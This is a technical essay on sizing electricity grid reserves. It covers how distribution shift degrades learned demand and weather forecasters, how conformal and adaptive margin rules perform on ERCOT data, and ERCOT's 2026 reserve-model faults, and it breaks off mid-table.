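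The British load shedding also worked less well than the number of disconnected customers suggests. By Ofgem's count, local companies cut off 892 MW of net demand, but demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW, apparently because about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Some of the generators that local companies disconnected had been providing reserve.

At 12:32, about 58 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. The remaining 42 percent was margin that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch the reactors by hand, and the voltage rose too fast for them to respond. Spain had also lost part of its planned margin the day before. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that one of ten plants scheduled to help control voltage became unavailable and the operator did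 not replace it. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the operator's daily calculations assumed that every plant would meet its obligations.

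## How distribution shift breaks a learned forecaster

Sizing a margin from past errors works only if future errors resemble past ones. With a learned forecaster, this depends on how closely present conditions resemble the training data. When conditions differ from that data, the forecast and the margin can both be wrong, even if both were calculated correctly.

To define distribution shift exactly, let x stand for a demand model's inputs, such as the forecast temperature and the hour, and y for the demand that follows. The training data have a joint distribution with two parts:

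P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y given x) is how likely each level of demand is for those inputs. Distribution shift means that at least one of these distributions differs between training and use.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

A change in how often each kind of input occurs can make a fixed margin fall short more often, even if every input stays within its old range. In the earlier example with calm and windy days, when half the days were windy, a margin of 1,645 MW fell short in about 5 percent of hours. If 80 percent of days are windy, it falls short in 8.5 percent, although errors on each kind of day are the same size as before.

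Record cold is harder, because the model has to extrapolate. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that flexible machine-learning methods excel where training data are dense but often degrade quickly outside that region. Suppose demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree below freezing down to −5°C, the coldest temperature in the data, and by 1,500 MW per degree after that, as heat pumps switch to less efficient backup heaters. At −10°C, a straight line fitted to the data is 2,500 MW too low. A model made of decision trees is about 7,500 MW too low, because its forecast stays flat beyond the coldest training example. Extrapolation doesn't always fail, though. ERCOT's day-ahead forecast of the February 2021 peak was nearly exact.

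The relation between inputs and demand can also change while the inputs look normal. Each new rooftop solar panel reduces the power that a household draws from the grid on a sunny afternoon, so an old model forecasts too much demand. New data centres have the opposite effect. If they add 1,000 MW around the clock, a model that uses only weather and the calendar will forecast 1,000 MW too little on average. Using recent demand as an input corrects some of this error, but only after the first day.

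Forecasts can cause a shift when people respond to them. Suppose a forecast of 80,000 MW leads large customers to expect high prices and cut their use by 3,000 MW, so actual demand is 77,000 MW. A model retrained on such days may forecast 77,000 MW. If customers then expect lower prices and don't cut their use, demand returns to 80,000 MW, and the forecast is 3,000 MW too low. ERCOT helps avoid this problem by leaving these cuts out of its published forecasts.

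### Drift, sudden change and bad luck

Some shifts are slow. Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, plot ERCOT's net load errors from 2022 to 2025. The spread changes with the seasons, and the average and the extremes change from year to year. This drift violates exchangeability, which standard methods require to guarantee coverage from a fixed set of past errors. Exchangeability means that shuffling past and future errors would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

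Reserve methods often make a similar assumption, that all errors within a group have the same distribution. Bhavsar, Pitchumani and Ortega-Vazquez, in *A Reforecasting-Based Dynamic Reserve Estimation for Variable Renewable Generation and Demand Uncertainty*, fitted a model to California data from 2019 and the first three months of 2020, then made this assumption after grouping the remaining errors by hour, season or year. Grouping by season can account for differences between winter and summer, but not between one winter and the next.

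Retraining helps with drift because last month's data are still mostly relevant. After a sudden change, there may be only a few days of relevant data, and the old data can outweigh them for months.

A large error doesn't prove that either has happened. In the earlier example with normal errors, an error of at least 2,800 MW occurs about once in 390 hours without a shift, and about once in 28 hours if the forecast has become 1,000 MW too low on average. One such error is therefore evidence of a shift, but it could still be due to chance.

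### The same margin after a shift

Distribution shift can make a margin fall short much more often. The table shows what happens when the errors change but the margin stays at 1,645 MW, the size set for errors with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

| Errors in use | Hours short | Expected uncovered deviation | Margin needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | 5% | 21 MW | 1,645 MW |
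| Standard deviation rises to 1,500 MW | 14% | 104 MW | 2,470 MW |
| Forecast is 1,000 MW too low on average | 26% | 157 MW | 2,645 MW |
| Both | 33% | 330 MW | 3,470 MW |

With a larger margin, fewer hours fall short after a shift, but the shift increases their number by a larger factor. A margin of 2,880 MW should fall short in 0.2 percent of hours. With either the wider spread or the bias, it falls short in about 3 percent, roughly 14 times as often. An operator who has paid for very high reliability can therefore lose most of it to a fairly modest shift.

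### The lockdowns of 2020

The Covid-19 lockdowns suddenly changed the relation between inputs and electricity demand. A model that used only weather and the calendar received ordinary inputs for a mild Tuesday in April 2020, but offices and many factories were closed. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdowns lowered demand by 5,600 MW in France and 3,300 MW in Germany.

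Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that French forecasting models performed poorly from the start of the lockdown. They substantially reduced the errors by updating the models as new data arrived and by using demand data from Italy's lockdown to anticipate the change in France.

Another approach was to add the missing input. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) describes a way to correct day-ahead forecasts using data on how much people were moving around. The correction needed very few observations from the lockdown period and reduced errors by nearly 25 to 40 percent, or 2 to 4 percentage points. These figures imply errors of very roughly 5 to 16 percent before the correction, compared with California's recent average of about 2.3 percent.

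At first the forecasts were too high, which is less dangerous than forecasting too low. But once a model adapts to a temporary drop in demand, its forecasts can stay low after demand recovers. One method in the 2024 study estimated the recent level of demand and held it constant for a year, so its forecasts from spring 2020 were too low for much of the following year as demand recovered. Operators don't set tomorrow's reserves from a year-ahead forecast, but a day-ahead model that adapts too slowly can also underestimate demand when a lockdown ends.

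### AI weather models and record weather

Learned models now forecast the weather as well as demand. Weather provides many more opportunities than demand to test forecasts of extremes, because somewhere in the world sets a new weather record almost every day.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The weather in 2020 broke records from 1979 to 2017 in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one place at one time, so a single heat wave can account for many.

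Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES in ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate in record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one version of the learned model FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5). They then tested both on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

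The version trained on the full dataset forecast strong storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version weakened the storm. It was just as accurate as the full version on ordinary weather, so average accuracy did not reveal the problem. For a third version, the researchers removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. It also did well, so the smaller dataset was not the cause.

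The model could partly make up for missing storms in one ocean with storms from another. Versions trained without strong storms in either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific still had some skill there. But strong storms outside the tropics, which form through different processes, didn't help.

### Where learned models do better

Part of HRES's advantage over learned models may come from comparing different types of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A learned model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 40°C, so it would not forecast a new record even though there is a 50 percent chance of one. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, so it might forecast 42°C.

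*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on weather over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. Records were also 48 percent more common than the physics ensemble predicted three days ahead, while WeatherNext 2 predicted their frequency to within about 3 percent.

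A standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble reduced the share of missed records to between 9 and 16 percent, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. The learned ensembles still had better scores on extremes overall. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports a similar result for 178 tropical cyclones. The two learned models in operational use had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near cyclones than globally.

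The results are less clear for the most extreme records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on weather up to two standard deviations beyond the local record, with the standard deviation based on how much monthly extremes vary from year to year. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61 percent better than the physics ensemble for extreme heat at this level, but most of that gain came from giving less probability to extreme heat that didn't occur. In the 28 cases where it did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 percent worse. Fewer false alarms would save a grid operator money, but they don't provide reserve when record heat occurs.

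During extreme cold events, all four learned ensembles did better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's error score was about half as large. The results for wind were mixed, which matters for net load. Rankings also sometimes reversed when Van Velthoven and colleagues changed the dataset they used as the truth. The choice of dataset may help explain why they found that the physics ensemble predicted the most extreme heat far too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too rarely.

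Evidence now shows that learned models can forecast some record weather. The cyclone experiment still shows a real limit, because it compared versions of the same model, so differences in the type of forecast can't explain the result. The two findings are compatible because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather from another region in a global model's training data. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models forecast the February 2021 winter storm in North America well but did worse than HRES on that year's heat wave in the Pacific Northwest.

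Demand models can learn less from other regions' data than weather models can. A cold front follows the same physics in Texas and Ukraine, but the two places have different buildings, heaters and electricity prices.

### General models for electricity demand

Developers train time-series foundation models on data from many fields, and users can apply them to a new series with little or no further training. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two such models forecast demand better than a neural network trained on one year of local data, but slightly worse than models trained on much more local data. Foundation models might therefore be useful soon after a sudden change, when relevant local data are scarce.

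Learned forecasters depend on good inputs. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on electricity demand from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*. They gave some models the actual values of next-day inputs such as temperature, then added random noise to those values. One unit of noise is the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of that input. The table shows average percentage errors for New England from Chronos-2, a general model they trained further on local data, and TimesNet, which they trained only on local data.

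| Next-day inputs | Chronos-2 | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.67% | 1.91% |
| One unit of noise | 2.46% | 2.19% |
| Five units of noise | 7.29% | 5.17% |
| None | 3.23% | 4.02% |

Chronos-2 did better than the other model with exact next-day inputs but worse with noisy ones. When the inputs were very noisy, both models did worse than with no next-day inputs at all. The noise was independent from hour to hour, which is probably easier to handle than the errors in a real storm, when a temperature forecast can be too warm all day.

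Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, object to random noise for a similar reason. They want tests built around specific events, such as a surge in demand combined with failed sensors, with adjustable severity. This seems right, but one of their main examples, the 2021 Texas storm, is weak evidence against demand models because most of the week-ahead error came from the temperature forecast.

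Forecasts can fail on unusual days even without extreme weather. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2, without local training, was competitive on data from local power lines and individual customers but failed to capture special events in a German grid operator's data. They also found that continuous retraining was important for accuracy.

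*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence on forecasting demand in extreme weather. Its model, designed to widen its range of forecasts when inputs are unfamiliar, kept 90.1 percent coverage in cold snaps, against a target of 90 percent. But the cold snaps in the test data may not have been colder than those in the training data, so this is an easier test than record cold.

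### A learned dispatch model under heavy load

Neural networks that imitate a dispatch solver can fail much more severely. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained several of them. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, a basic network had an average error of 0.711 percent of plant output. Without retraining, its error rose to 78.020 percent on a heavily loaded version of the same grid.

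The test changed the limits on the grid as well as demand, and the network had no input that described the new limits, so it could hardly have stayed within them. When Liu and colleagues changed only demand, roughly doubling its standard deviation, errors and other performance measures typically became about three times worse. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of demand alone, though the effect is still large.

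Some networks were trained with penalties for breaking the grid's limits, but the penalties were based on the old limits and didn't prevent the failure. Many of the networks' answers looked cheaper than the correct ones because they broke the limits, so an operator who checked only the cost might have thought the network was doing well.

The two methods that kept violations low both followed the network with an optimisation step that used the new limits. On the 118-point grid under normal conditions, one took about 4.5 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.4 for the basic network. The other, which used more realistic equations, took over half a second, about 50 times as long as the basic network.

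### Why forecasters fail together

Using several forecasters protects against a shift only if they don't all make the same error, and they often share a source. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) uses a Texas dataset in which the day-ahead wind and solar forecasts both come from a single ECMWF ensemble. If that ensemble misplaces a storm front, both forecasts may be wrong, and so may any demand forecast that uses the same weather data.

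Switching to an AI weather model doesn't necessarily provide an independent forecast. Many of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and most start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made with a physics model. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models they tested tended to err on the same record-breaking events, possibly because the models had learned the same biases from shared training data.

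For n forecasters with equally large errors and the same correlation between each pair, the average of their forecasts has an error of:

standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ n)

Suppose an operator averages four forecasts whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 500 MW, and a margin of about 820 MW covers 95 percent of hours. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 922 MW, and the same margin falls short in about 19 percent of hours. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation cannot reduce the standard deviation below 894 MW.

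The correlated forecasts also look more trustworthy because they agree more closely. The difference between any two has a standard deviation of 632 MW, compared with 1,414 MW for independent forecasts. An operator who treats close agreement as a sign of accuracy may cut the margin when all four are wrong in the same direction.

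## Margins that correct themselves

When a margin starts to fall short more often than planned, an operator can enlarge it without knowing why the errors have grown. Statisticians have developed rules that do this automatically, and have proved that these rules keep the long-run miss rate near a target whatever forecaster the operator uses. How much the rules protect a grid depends on how fast they react and on what counts as a miss.

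### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a known chance of being large enough. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, start with a simple version called split conformal prediction. The operator divides the past data in two, fits a model to one half and uses it to forecast the other. Each of these forecasts gets a score, which is higher if the forecast was worse. For upward reserve, the score can be the forecast error itself. The operator then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes one near the top as the margin:

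position in the list = coverage target × (number of scores + 1), rounded up

With 99 scores and a target of 95 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest score. Tomorrow's error will bring the number of scores to 100. If all 100 are interchangeable, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the margin has a 95 percent chance of covering it.

This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any model and any error distribution. A poor model gets a large margin. A target of 95 percent requires at least 19 scores, and a target of 99.8 percent requires at least 499. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, and only an infinite margin provides the guarantee.

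An operator can also use the method to correct learned quantiles. Each score is then the amount by which an error exceeded the learned margin. If the chosen score is 150 MW, the operator adds 150 MW to every learned margin, so the margin rises from 820 MW to 970 MW on a calm day and from 2,170 MW to 2,320 MW on a windy day.

The weak point is the condition that past and future errors are interchangeable, because distribution shift breaks it. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) gives an example from weather-driven power outages. Its model used scores from 2023 to set ranges for 2024, when the mix of hazards was different. The ranges covered 86.1 percent of outcomes overall, against a target of 90 percent, but only 47.6 percent for tropical cyclones.

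### Adjusting after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the condition by letting the margin respond to its own record. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a running level, which is the share of past scores allowed to exceed the margin. After each period it changes the level:

next level = level + step × (target miss rate − miss)

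Here "miss" is 1 if the margin fell short and 0 if it was large enough. With a target of 5 percent and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points, which widens the margin, and a success raises the level by 0.025 points, which narrows it. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, so the level stays about the same when one period in 20 is a miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up all the updates and rearranging:

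average miss rate = target + (first level − last level) ÷ (step × number of periods)

The level cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the method sets an infinite margin, so a miss is impossible and the level rises. If it goes above 100 percent, the method makes a miss certain and the level falls. The difference between the first and last levels is therefore limited, while the number of periods keeps growing, so the average miss rate approaches the target. The proof assumes nothing about where the errors came from, so it would hold even if an opponent chose them.

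The guarantee depends on the infinite margin, which no grid can hold. If an operator finds no more capacity to buy while the level is below zero, misses can continue and the guarantee no longer applies.

A larger step makes the margin adjust faster but also makes it less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step, the chance of a miss keeps swinging between very low and very high values, even under steady conditions. If the step shrinks over time, the margin can settle at the right value, but it responds less to a late shift.

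*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some of this instability is unavoidable. Over a year of 8,760 independent hours, a margin with exactly a 5 percent chance of missing each hour would miss 438 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. A rule can keep the count much closer to 438 than that only by changing margins that were already right.

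### Adjusting for the size of misses

Adaptive conformal inference reacts equally to a shortfall of 10 MW and one of 5,000 MW. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replaced the miss in the update rule with any measure of loss that has an upper limit, and called the result rolling risk control. In an October 2026 study of ERCOT's reserves, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues use the uncovered deviation, the part of the error beyond the margin. The rule then changes the reserve in megawatts:

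next addition = addition + step × (uncovered deviation − budget)

With a budget of 55 MW and a step of 0.1, the reserve grows by 100 MW after a day with an average uncovered deviation of 1,055 MW and shrinks by 5.5 MW after a day with none.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a version with a fixed margin, which again requires past and future to be interchangeable. The rolling version doesn't, but its proof requires that some finite addition be enough to keep the loss within budget on every day, and that the loss have a cap. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues set the cap at the largest error from 2022 and 2023. If a later shortfall is larger, the guarantee applies only to the part up to the cap, though the grid is still short by the full amount.

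### A two-year test on ERCOT data

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues fitted their models and fixed all settings with data from 2022 and 2023, then simulated 2024 and 2025 day by day. The underlying forecaster, which they refitted every month, used gradient-boosted trees to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the net load error from the demand, wind and solar forecasts, the hour and the date.

The simulation followed ERCOT's timetable, which requires inputs for the day-ahead market by 10:00 the day before. Tuesday's inputs are therefore due before all of Monday's errors are known, so Monday's errors first affect the reserve for Wednesday.

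The target was 90 percent coverage, with 5 percent of misses in each direction. These are the results with one correction for all hours of the day:

| Method | Downward misses | Upward misses | Mean total reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned percentiles, uncorrected | 4.95% | 9.27% | 7,535 MW |
| Conformal correction from the last 100 days | about 3.3% | about 6.4% | 8,520 MW |
| Adaptive, one level for both directions | about 3.3% | about 6.4% | 8,542 MW |
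| Adaptive, a level for each direction | 4.60% | 4.85% | 8,571 MW |

Without correction, the learned percentiles covered only 85.79 percent of hours, so monthly retraining did not keep up with the drift. The two methods in the middle rows covered just over 90 percent, but their upward misses, which can lead to load shedding, were nearly twice as common as their downward misses. Using separate levels fixed this imbalance and needed almost no more reserve than the other two corrections, and about 14 percent more than the uncorrected percentiles.

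It is less clear how much adaptive updating helped. The ordinary 100-day correction did about as well as the adaptive one when both treated the two directions together. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues did not test an ordinary correction that treated the directions separately. Such a correction might have come close to the best result.

Miss rates also varied by hour, from 2.48 to 8.67 percent, when each direction had its own level but individual hours did not. Using separate levels for all 24 hours narrowed the range to between 3.71 and 5.64 percent and raised the mean reserve by another 200 MW, to 8,771 MW.

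Rolling risk control had a budget for the average uncovered deviation of 55 MW upward and 48 MW downward. Reserves tuned on the earlier years left 73 MW uncovered upward and 19 MW downward. Rolling risk control reduced the upward figure to 57 MW and cut the mean total reserve from 9,536 to 9,027 MW. The whole saving came from downward reserve, which had been larger than necessary, while upward reserve rose by almost 350 MW.

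Here too, results were much worse in some hours than on average, and the worst hour exceeded its budget by 69.6 MW. Correcting each hour separately reduced that excess to 6.3 MW but raised the reserve to about 9,700 MW, more than the uncorrected method used.

### A four-day storm

The coverage results are closer to the target than the guarantee behind them requires. With a starting level of 5 percent and the study's step of 0.005 and two-day delay, the formula allows an upward miss rate of up to 6.6 percent over the 731 days of 2024 and 2025, which exceeds the target by the equivalent of about 12 full days of misses.

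A much shorter storm can black out a grid. Suppose ordinary errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, as in the earlier example, so the upward margin starts at 1,645 MW. The operator uses the study's rule with one upward level for all hours. A storm then makes the forecast 5,000 MW too low every hour for four days.

Each storm day lowers the level by 0.475 points, but the change takes effect two days later. The level is still 5 percent on the second day, 4.05 percent on the fourth, and 3.1 percent on the sixth, when the storm is over. If the past scores had stayed the same, even a level of 3.1 percent would give a margin of only about 1,870 MW.

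The past scores do change, and they have a larger effect. The rule uses the last 100 days, or 2,400 hourly scores, and each storm day adds 24 very high ones. On the fourth day, the level allows about 97 scores to exceed the margin. The first two storm days account for 48 of these, which leaves room for only 49 ordinary errors, so the margin rises to about 2,040 MW. On the sixth day, the level allows only 74 scores above the margin, but there are 96 storm scores, so the margin has to be as large as the storm errors.

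| Day | Weather | Level | Storm scores in use | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storm | 5% | 0 | 1,645 MW |
| 2 | Storm | 5% | 0 | 1,645 MW |
| 3 | Storm | 4.5% | 24 | 1,800 MW |
| 4 | Storm | 4.05% | 48 | 2,040 MW |
| 5 | Ordinary | 3.6% | 72 | 2,520 MW |
| 6 | Ordinary | 3.1% | 96 | 5,000 MW |

During the storm, the average shortfall is about 3,220 MW, compared with 3,355 MW with a fixed margin. The operator then pays for a 5,000 MW margin in ordinary weather for about five weeks, because the storm scores stay in use for 100 days and the level recovers by at most 0.025 points a day.

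Rolling risk control reacts to the size of the shortfall and does somewhat better. With the study's upward settings, it would add about 600 MW by the fourth day. This addition would peak at about 1,100 MW after the storm, then shrink by at most 5.5 MW a day.

The storm hardly affects the long-run average. If 5 percent of the hours on all other days are misses, the two-year rate is 5.5 percent, well within the guarantee.

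### What the average leaves out

With a 5 percent target, all of a year's misses could fall within about 18 days without violating the guarantee. Misses tend to cluster, as they did in the British reserve tests. Feldman and colleagues tested their method on five data sets, including power use, wind power and electricity prices. Overall coverage was on target, but misses followed one another more often than they would have with ideal margins.

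No rule that sets a finite margin can guarantee that the error will stay within it every day without assuming something about how conditions may change. The operator has to set the margin before the error occurs, and for any finite margin, some possible change in conditions would almost certainly push the error past it. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves this and offers guarantees for average miss rates instead, including averages over recent periods. But one missed day in a week is a miss rate of 14 percent, so a 5 percent limit on each week's average allows no missed days, which only an infinite margin could guarantee.

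The calculation leaves out plant outages, which caused most of the Texas shortage in February 2021. The day-ahead forecast of peak demand was good, so a rule based only on forecast errors would hardly have enlarged the margin.

The rule might even have reduced the margin. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues calculate errors from recorded demand, which falls when an operator cuts customers off. With 20,000 MW disconnected, the forecast would have looked far too high, and the rule would have counted those hours as successes. An operator who uses such a rule needs to add the disconnected demand back or leave those hours out of the updates.

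An operator could also meet the coverage target in every hour and still run short, because coverage does not measure whether the reserve can be delivered. The ERCOT study does not model whether power lines could carry the reserve to where it was needed, or how fast net load changed within the hour. Shen and colleagues, who use conformal prediction to size reserves for several zones at once, similarly note that their coverage target leaves out contingencies and limits on how fast plants can change output.

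### Remedies and their costs

Grouping similar conditions helps if the operator can recognise them in advance. In the study of weather-driven outages, separate corrections for each type of hazard raised coverage for tropical cyclones from 47.6 to 79.2 percent, still below the 90 percent target. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that no useful method can extend this to guaranteed coverage for each individual condition without assumptions about the data.

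The rule also adjusts slowly for small groups. If an operator keeps a separate level for severe cold, which occurs on five days a year, the rule has only 50 days of data after ten years. The allowance of about 12 extra days of misses applies to those 50 days, so the guarantee permits a miss rate of about 29 percent.

A larger step would have helped in the storm example. With a step of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the margin would reach 5,000 MW on the third day, but the rule would set an infinite margin on the fourth. The first two days would be no better, because the two-day delay applies whatever the step size. The larger step would also narrow the margin faster in calm weather. Two weeks without a miss would raise the level from 5 to 8.5 percent and cut the margin to about 1,370 MW, possibly just before a storm.

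More elaborate rules are designed to react quickly without such large swings. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) borrows from industrial controllers, and adds a response to accumulated misses and a forecast of the next score. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, trace part of the delay to old scores from outdated models. They recalculate every past score with the current model, which made prediction ranges up to about 30 percent narrower in their tests. To keep the calculation fast, they limit the method to certain types of model, which do not include the boosted trees in the ERCOT study.

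*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six such rules on about six weeks of electricity demand from New South Wales. Coverage was between 92.7 and 95 percent for all six, but the longest run of misses varied from one half-hour to seven. One rule, which changes the margin directly after each outcome, never missed twice in a row. Another had an infinite average range because it sometimes set no limit. The rules could learn from each half-hour before the next one, so the results may not hold for reserves that an operator fixes a day ahead.

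An operator can also set a minimum margin from a stress scenario, such as a repeat of the worst storm on record, and let the adaptive rule raise the margin above that minimum but never lower it below. This is the one remedy that works on the first day of a storm. At the earlier price of $10 for each megawatt held for an hour, holding 5,000 MW instead of 1,645 MW all year would cost about $294 million more. Doing so on only the ten most threatening days would add about $8 million, but the operator would then rely on a weather forecast to pick the right days. The scenario has no agreed probability, so someone has to decide how bad a storm to prepare for. The extra reserve has to come from plants that will run in that storm.

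## When the model that sizes the reserve is wrong: ERCOT in 2026

Any rule for sizing a margin, adaptive or not, also depends on software that handles the data correctly. On July 27, 2026, ERCOT disclosed that faults in the model that sizes two of its reserves had left the requirement about 3,700 MW too low, on average, since January. No emergency had followed, and ERCOT, its market monitor and power companies disagree about what that proves.

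### How the 2026 method works

For 2026, ERCOT replaced its percentile rules for ECRS and Non-Spin with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of past events and counts how often they lead to a bad outcome. The change followed findings in the Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Review of Ancillary Services in the ERCOT Market* (2024).

The simulation starts with four years of records. It uses net load forecast errors from 30 minutes and six hours ahead, and adds the capacity that conventional plants lost to breakdowns over six hours. ERCOT enlarges the solar errors to allow for new solar plants. It then subtracts the headroom credit described earlier, 60 percent at night and 25 percent by day. The remainder is the net risk. According to Mago, who presented the method to ERCOT's board, reserves fall short when:

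ECRS + Non-Spin < net risk + the larger of (Regulation Up + RRS) and 3,000 MW

The 3,000 MW is the Watch threshold. The other term is there because ECRS and Non-Spin have to replace the faster reserves after operators use them. If Regulation Up and RRS add up to 3,200 MW in some hour and the net risk is 2,000 MW, ERCOT needs 5,200 MW of ECRS and Non-Spin.

The program adjusts the reserve for each hour of the day in each month, 288 values in all, until the chance of a shortfall is one in ten years. It then divides the total between the two products according to the forecast errors at the two lead times.

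This statistical simulation replays past errors instead of fitting a model to predict them, so it is not a learned forecaster. But a learned model of the 95th percentile would use the same error records. If those records understated the errors, the model would learn margins that were too small, and a test on held-out data from the same records would still show good coverage.

### What went wrong

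In a notice to market participants, *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), ERCOT blamed several errors in how the model processed and aligned its forecast-error inputs, along with problems in the optimisation. Together they made net load look more predictable than it was. The notice does not describe the individual errors.

Misaligned data can shrink a reserve margin. Suppose, as an invented example, that demand errors and renewable shortfalls each have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and that their correlation is 0.5 because the same weather causes both. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1,732 MW. If a program pairs each demand error with the renewable shortfall from a different day, the correlation disappears and the calculated standard deviation falls to 1,414 MW.

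With normally distributed errors, a margin meant to fall short for one hour in ten years is then about 6,000 MW instead of 7,300 MW. It would actually fall short for about 24 hours in ten years. Each forecast error in the data is still recorded correctly, so someone who checked only the demand records or only the wind and solar records would find nothing wrong.

ERCOT's result also looked plausible because it was close to the previous year's. Mago told the board that the amounts for 2026 were similar to those for 2025 but better matched to the risky hours. The market monitor calculated an average of 5,108 MW, after adjusting its calculations to fit ERCOT's preliminary figures. If the final amounts were close to that, the corrected requirement would be about 8,800 MW, or 72 percent more. An increase that large would surely have prompted questions.

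ERCOT's committee of market participants endorsed the method in August 2025, with seven opposing votes, according to *TAC Report* (Smith, 2025). The board recommended it in September and the commission approved it on November 6, as ERCOT (2025) told the market. These votes covered the method but not the program that implemented it, which contained the faults. Another committee discussed the 2027 version and a plan to set reserves dynamically from 2028 at its meeting on July 9, 2026, less than three weeks before the disclosure, according to minutes published by ERCOT (2026).

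### ERCOT's response

ERCOT left the August amounts unchanged, although it acknowledged that they did not comply with the approved method. It said it would watch conditions closer to real time and buy more reserve or order plants to start if the risk looked high. On August 6, it asked the commission for an exception to let it keep buying the posted amounts for the rest of the year.

ERCOT also planned one correction, described in its *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026). From September 1, it raised Non-Spin in a limited number of hours, mostly overnight, so that ECRS plus Non-Spin would at least equal Regulation Up plus RRS. This restored the minimum for replacing the fast reserves but not the full 3,700 MW.

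ERCOT seems to have made up some of the difference by ordering plants to run outside the market. In *Comments on ERCOT’s 2027 Ancillary Service Methodology*, Holt and Ögelman (2026) counted 732 plant-hours of such orders from July 29 to August 25 under a new label, "Capacity AS", compared with 221 for capacity reasons in the previous four weeks. They work for the Lower Colorado River Authority, which owns power plants and would rather sell reserve than run on orders that cover only its costs. The timing still supports their view that the disclosure changed ERCOT's behaviour.

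ERCOT intended to use the corrected model for 2027. Under its timetable, the board would vote on September 15 and the commission in November or December.

### How cautious the model should be

The program's settings would have been disputed even without its faults. The market monitor (IMM) accepted the idea of a simulation but thought ERCOT had chosen a cautious value for every input. The table compares the cases in the IMM's revised memo of August 22, 2025, which Mago's board paper includes.

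| | ERCOT | Monitor's compromise | Monitor's base case |
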